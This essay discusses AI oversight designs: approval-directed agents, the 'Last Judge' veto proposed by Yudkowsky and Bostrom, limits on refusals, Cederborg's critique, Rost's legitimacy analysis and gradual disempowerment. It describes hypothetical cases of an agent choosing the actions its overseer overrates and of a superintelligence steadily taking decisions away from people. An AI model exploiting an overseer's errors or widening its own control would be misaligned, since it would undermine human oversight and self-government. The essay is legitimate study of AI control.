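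Using approval as a target has drawbacks. The agent acts only on ideas that look good to both itself and the overseer, so a brilliant chess move that the overseer can't appreciate gets a low rating. More seriously, mistakes in the ratings can affect which action the agent takes. A vetoed system with harmful ends needs to find one bad plan that the reviewer would wrongly accept. An approval-directed agent has no harmful ends, but because it searches for the highest rating, it might still choose the action the overseer overrates most. Christiano's main answer is to make the overseer more capable than the agent, if necessary by strengthening both together in small steps. Nobody knows whether people could keep doing this until the agent is superintelligent.

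The overseer's ratings also need to be finer than yes or no. In one of Christiano's examples, an agent must decide whether to drive across a bridge. It estimates a 1 per cent chance that the bridge will collapse, and it believes the overseer knows whether it will. If she gives the best action a 1 and every other action a 0, the agent drives across, because crossing is 99 per cent likely to be the best action. To stop it, she would need to rate a fatal crossing far lower than an unnecessary detour.

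Designers could also give the overseer of an approval-directed agent a veto. If the agent predicted her ratings accurately, she would rarely use it, because the agent would not choose an action she disliked when it had a better one. She would veto actions when the agent had misjudged what she wanted, but if it had predicted her rating correctly and her own judgment was wrong, she would still approve the action.

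## Why some designers want the veto to stay weak

Yudkowsky and Bostrom deliberately withhold from the reviewer the power to amend plans or issue commands. The machine they have in mind is meant to carry out humanity's wishes, so any extra control for the reviewer leaves everyone else with less.

### An off switch but no steering wheel

Yudkowsky's rule for programmers was "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." He thought steering would amount to taking over the world, because the people who write the first superintelligence are ordinary people with no claim to a bigger vote than anyone else. But he thought they were always allowed to stop, because nobody has to finish building a machine they want no part in.

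The case for a weak veto depends on a moral difference between refusing and choosing. That difference shrinks with each refusal, because someone who can refuse often enough ends up choosing the outcome. Yudkowsky called it gerrymandering to flip through acceptable solutions for one that suits the programmers especially well, so he suggested allowing about three tries. If the first try failed, he wanted the team to rethink its whole strategy before the second.

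He objected to people picking a future because they like what is in it, but he did allow some searching. If the first definition of what humanity "wants" gives no coherent answer, the machine may test others. It must search a small set, look only for coherence, settle for an adequate answer and never force agreement where none exists. A Last Judge then checks that the answer makes sense.

To test his rules, Yudkowsky asked what advice he would give al-Qaeda programmers who honestly feared making a mistake. He would tell them not to check whether humanity ends up following their religion, so he should not check whether it ends up sharing his own views. He would even prefer them not to find out, because a preview of a world of atheists would tempt them to meddle. This explains why Arbital's version takes such care to stop the volunteer from telling the programmers anything beyond yes or no.

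Yudkowsky accepted that the rule could lead to an unfair future. Perhaps only a fifth of humanity cares about fairness, and the extrapolated wishes of the rest would take away that fifth's vote. He called this a real possibility but would not write a bill of rights into the machine to prevent it, because he expected to get at least three out of ten rights wrong. A Last Judge could stop such a future, but nobody on the team could replace it with a fairer one.

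The case for a weak veto depends on two questionable premises. The first is that the starting definition of humanity's wishes already treats people fairly. If it favours the programmers, a ban on adjustments keeps that mistake in place. The second is that stopping does no harm. Yudkowsky wrote that a refusal leaves humanity no worse off than before, but he also expected some careless project to destroy the Earth eventually unless a safe machine came first. Humanity's position after a refusal may therefore be very bad, and he conceded that continuing despite accusations of gerrymandering might be better than letting humanity perish.

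### Whether the past should have a veto over the future

Yudkowsky also doubted whether the past should have a veto over the future. He asked readers to imagine Americans of 1800 seeing the America of 2000. The abolitionists would be glad that slavery had ended, but most would recoil from interracial marriage, and some might wonder whether abolition was a good idea if it led to that. He was sure that even if things went well, something in humanity's future would horrify people today, precisely because things would get better.

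Bostrom similarly argues (p. 210) that people today probably still hold some gravely mistaken moral beliefs, so permanently building current convictions into a superintelligence could be a disaster. He notes that medieval Europeans considered watching a political prisoner being tortured to death respectable entertainment, and that Parisians still burned cats for fun in the sixteenth century.

If every forecast horrifies the Last Judge, whether the future is good or bad, her horror doesn't help her tell them apart. She has to separate what is shocking from what is terrible, which is why Yudkowsky wanted a judge known for tolerance. In his example of how hard this could be, a future civilisation lets infants develop according to their own extrapolated wishes, into minds that never become human. The Last Judge would see the grieving parents, read the sophisticated moral philosophy that justified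 it, and have to decide whether to shut the machine down.

This argument supports limiting the reviewer to a veto, because a person from 1800 would do harm by refusing the future but more harm by editing it. It gives less support to tolerating shocking futures in general. A machine with a faulty goal might also produce a shocking future and defend it with excellent arguments, and a reviewer who has trained herself to distrust her own shock could accept that future along with the good ones.

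Yudkowsky also wanted a veto within the extrapolation itself, so that preventing something would take less agreement than bringing it about. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that humanity's distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive can understand. He thought that was a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying existing cheesecakes, since protecting them would do little harm if they turned out to be worthless.

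This rule gives the future a veto over the present. A Last Judge does the reverse, so the rule doesn't show that one living reviewer should be able to stop everything. Yudkowsky also reclassified the rule within days of drafting it, as an optional feature that the initial machine might not need, because he worried that requiring broad agreement would make it too hard to escape the programmers' first attempt. The reasoning behind the rule still helps the case for a bare veto, since a reviewer needs to understand much less to say "stop" responsibly than to say "do this instead".

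### Bostrom's reasons

The first drawback of a preview that Bostrom discusses (page 226) is that it could threaten peace between factions. Opposing groups might all agree to let the machine work out humanity's wishes, because each is confident that wiser people would take its side. With a preview, some groups would learn that they had lost while the machine was not yet running and they could still fight over it.

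The agreement works rather like John Rawls's veil of ignorance, which Bostrom describes in a note on pages 285–286. People behind the veil choose the rules of a society without knowing what place they will have in it, which pushes them towards fair rules. A preview removes that ignorance. One objection is that an agreement that holds only while the losers don't know they have lost is hardly consent to the result. And if the worry is about leaks, a bare veto is not enough, because someone also has to keep the forecast secret from the factions.

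His second worry applies to a different kind of machine, one designed to do what is morally right whether or not people want it. A supporter of that design might fear that its sponsors would back out if they saw every sacrifice that morality required. Sponsors who could edit the plan would presumably delete the sacrifices. But this argument assumes that the machine has got morality right. If it hasn't, the sponsors' reluctance might be the only sign of the mistake.

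The last argument concerns taste. Bostrom suggests that people may have reason to prefer a future with some surprise, wildness and room to grow. They would be less likely to get one if they could choose every detail and reject any proposal that didn't suit them at the time.

He finds the question less clear-cut than it first seems, but thinks using a preview is prudent on balance if one is available. His proposal of a limited veto follows directly (pp. 226–227), and he adds no argument for the limit in note 44 (p. 299).

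Bostrom writes on page 227 that the main purpose of ratification is to make a catastrophic error less likely. He considers perfecting the details much less important, for two reasons. The universe has such vast resources that a plan can waste a good deal and still leave plenty for everyone. And a superintelligence that starts out approximately right may find and repair its remaining faults. If both are true, the reviewer loses little by accepting an imperfect plan and doesn't need the power to correct it.

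This argument depends on the system starting out "approximately right", because a machine repairs only what it recognises as a fault. On the same page, Bostrom warns that a system with a sufficiently wrong theory of how to make decisions may see no reason to switch to a better one. The same could happen with values. If Bela's system thinks that farmers need only their deeds and not a say in what they plant, more intelligence will make it better at planning their crops but may not lead it to give them a say.

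### What a limit on refusals does

A limit on the number of drafts changes how a sensible reviewer uses her veto. Suppose she scores each draft by how much she likes it, and every score from 0 to 100 is equally likely. The fallback is worth 0. If she will see at most three drafts, she should accept the first if it scores 62.5 or more, because that is the average score she can expect if she waits for the other two. If she can see sixteen, she should accept the first only if it scores about 90 or more. With no limit and no downside to waiting, she would refuse almost everything.

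All these drafts are better than no launch, so her refusals only help her get a draft she likes more. Yudkowsky and Bostrom want to discourage this behaviour, and a limit does discourage it.

A limit of three drafts also discourages refusals based on serious doubts. Suppose each draft has a 30 per cent chance of being intolerable, independent of the others. Before the first draft, the chance that all three are intolerable and the project ends with nothing is 2.7 per cent. It rises to 9 per cent after one refusal and 30 per cent after two. A reviewer with serious doubts about the first draft therefore has a strong reason to accept it anyway, and by the third draft she may accept a loss of farmland that she would have refused at the start.

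A limit on the number of drafts protects people from a reviewer who makes mistakes. Suppose nine drafts in ten would be disastrous, and she misjudges 10 per cent of the disastrous drafts and 10 per cent of the good ones. If the builders keep writing new drafts until she accepts one, there is a 50 per cent chance that the accepted draft will be a disaster. If they stop after three, the chance of launching a disaster falls to about 22 per cent. They also have about a 22 per cent chance of launching a good draft, and a 55 per cent chance of launching nothing.

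It is fair to make a team stop after three refusals in a row, because they suggest that the team doesn't know how to specify a good goal. Yudkowsky said that programmers who needed more than three tries were incompetent, even if they saved the human species. But the limit only helps if the builders actually stop.

### If the goal is wrong

Cederborg's *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* describes how designers might launch despite a veto. A sensible team's judge keeps refusing, while a rival is about to launch a machine with a terrible goal. The team knows about the rival and concludes, reasonably but wrongly, that the refusals come from a fault in the judge, so it disables the judge and launches. A limit on refusals could make this more likely, because obeying the final refusal would mean letting the rival launch unopposed. Cederborg also considers reckless people who remove the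 judge because their goal seems obviously correct and nobody has yet found a flaw in it.

He does not reject the Last Judge, but argues that working out which goal a superintelligence should have is still urgent with one in place. He compares a judge to a seat belt, which helps a sane driver but endangers one who believes it protects against everything.

Cederborg compares the veto to brakes, which might prevent a crash and so let the driver reach a place where something far worse happens. A judge who reliably stops botched launches could help a team give a machine exactly the goal the team intended. If that goal is bad enough, success would be worse than a botched launch. He thinks some goals would lead to outcomes far worse than extinction.

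Most of his essay is about judges who are idealised versions of a real person. Suppose the team wants to idealise a man called Steve, but its procedure rests on a mistake about what a human mind is. The resulting mind knows it isn't quite human and is uncomfortable blocking anything humans have started, so it approves every launch. Steve doesn't object because he doesn't see what is wrong with the project; if he had, he would not have joined it. The machine doesn't object either, because the faulty definitions are its goal.

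The story is contrived, but its structure is plausible. If the machine's goal and its judge both depend on a procedure for idealising people, one hidden mistake can spoil both. A living judge avoids that problem. But a judge from the project's own team probably shares the team's blind spots and is the most tempted to gerrymander, and both are reasons to choose an outsider.

Cederborg is right that choosing a good goal remains urgent even with a veto. A judge who catches 90 per cent of bad goals still lets a tenth of them through, so a team that halves its chance of choosing a bad goal still halves the risk. Designers who justify a weak veto by saying that the goal is nearly right would also be arguing in a circle if they treated the veto as a reason to worry less about the goal.

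### Whether refusing is enough of a say

Even if the goal is right and the judge is reliable, people might still deserve to help make their future, beyond having one person who can reject it on their behalf.

Yudkowsky would answer that people have a say, because the machine takes its direction from everybody's wishes. He also hoped it would do little. It might give humanity what he called emergency first aid and a small set of background rules that people could learn, then leave them to run their own lives. As people became wiser, their actual votes would come to decide matters directly.

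Until then, a prediction can overrule a person. Yudkowsky accepted that, between friends, someone who has heard the argument and still disagrees should have the final say, but he did not hold the machine to this standard. If it could tell that someone's future self would be horrified by her present decision, the machine might follow the future self's judgment instead. Even if the prediction is perfect, she has not taken part in the decision as a voter or juror does.

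Rost (2026), in *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance*, asks whether any superintelligence could hold power legitimately. His test case is deliberately modest. The system has authority over one defined area, such as checking compliance with treaties, while human governments keep everything else. People can suspend, replace or dissolve it, and must renew its mandate from time to time. He also assumes that it at least tries to do its job. He then applies six conditions, each of which he considers necessary:

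| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Fails, because citizens can't assess reasons that no human mind can follow |
| Non-domination (nobody has unchecked power to interfere) | Fails, because the gap in ability itself gives the system that power |
| Subsidiarity (decisions stay at the lowest level that can handle them) | Fails, because the system's success keeps widening its role |
| Institutional resilience | Fails, because everything depends on one system |
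| Accountability | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility (the system accepts correction and shutdown) | Depends on technical progress that nobody has yet demonstrated |

Rost thinks better institutions might repair the failures of subsidiarity and resilience. He argues that the first two failures need new political theory, because existing theory has always assumed that rulers and ruled have comparable minds. He cites the philosopher David Estlund's point that knowing better than others doesn't give anyone the right to be their boss.

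The most promising defence Rost finds comes from Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law. On Raz's view, an authority can be legitimate if obeying it helps people do what they already had good reason to do. They needn't follow its reasoning as long as they can judge its record. A reviewer who approves plans one at a time has a record to judge, but a Last Judge doesn't, because the machine hasn't done anything yet. Even for the reviewer, Rost warns that a superintelligence could anticipate and shape the measures people use to judge it.

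People in his test case have much more than a bare veto, and he still finds that the system dominates them. He argues that a formal power to override it is not enough if they cannot use it in practice. Someone who can only refuse plans from a running system seems worse off. A veto before launch avoids this problem, but once one person accepts the system, everyone else has to live under it and cannot recall it.

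Rost considers the objection that a superintelligence was bound to fail standards taken from democratic theory. He replies that not everything fails them, since central banks largely satisfy the condition on accountability. That answers the charge that the standards are rigged, but someone who cares only about results can still reject them. Yudkowsky might add that his machine claims no moral authority and that nobody would have to agree with it. This defense is weaker than it seems, because domination depends on what a system can do to people, whether or not it claims a right to do it.

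People can also lose control without ever seeing a plan they have reason to reject. Rost expects the system's role to widen partly through ordinary lawmaking, as legislatures see it do well in one area and give it another. Each transfer is properly authorized, but together they leave human governments with little to do.

Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that even incremental progress in AI could lead to an existential catastrophe by eroding human influence over society's main systems. Current trends and incentives could be enough to cause this, without a sudden leap in ability or an openly hostile machine. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they explicitly or implicitly assume uninterrupted technological progress.

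A reviewer with a veto over each plan might do little to slow this erosion. Suppose every plan is better than the fallback but also transfers to the system 2 per cent of the decisions people still make. After 100 approvals, people make about 13 per cent of the decisions they made at the start. The reviewer could have prevented this only by refusing plans that were better than the fallback, and a limit of three refusals would have made almost no difference. *Gradual Disempowerment* recommends moderating the growth of AI's influence and finding ways to strengthen people's influence, through research, regulation and international coordination. Refusing plans can help moderate that growth, but it cannot give people back the decisions they have already handed over.
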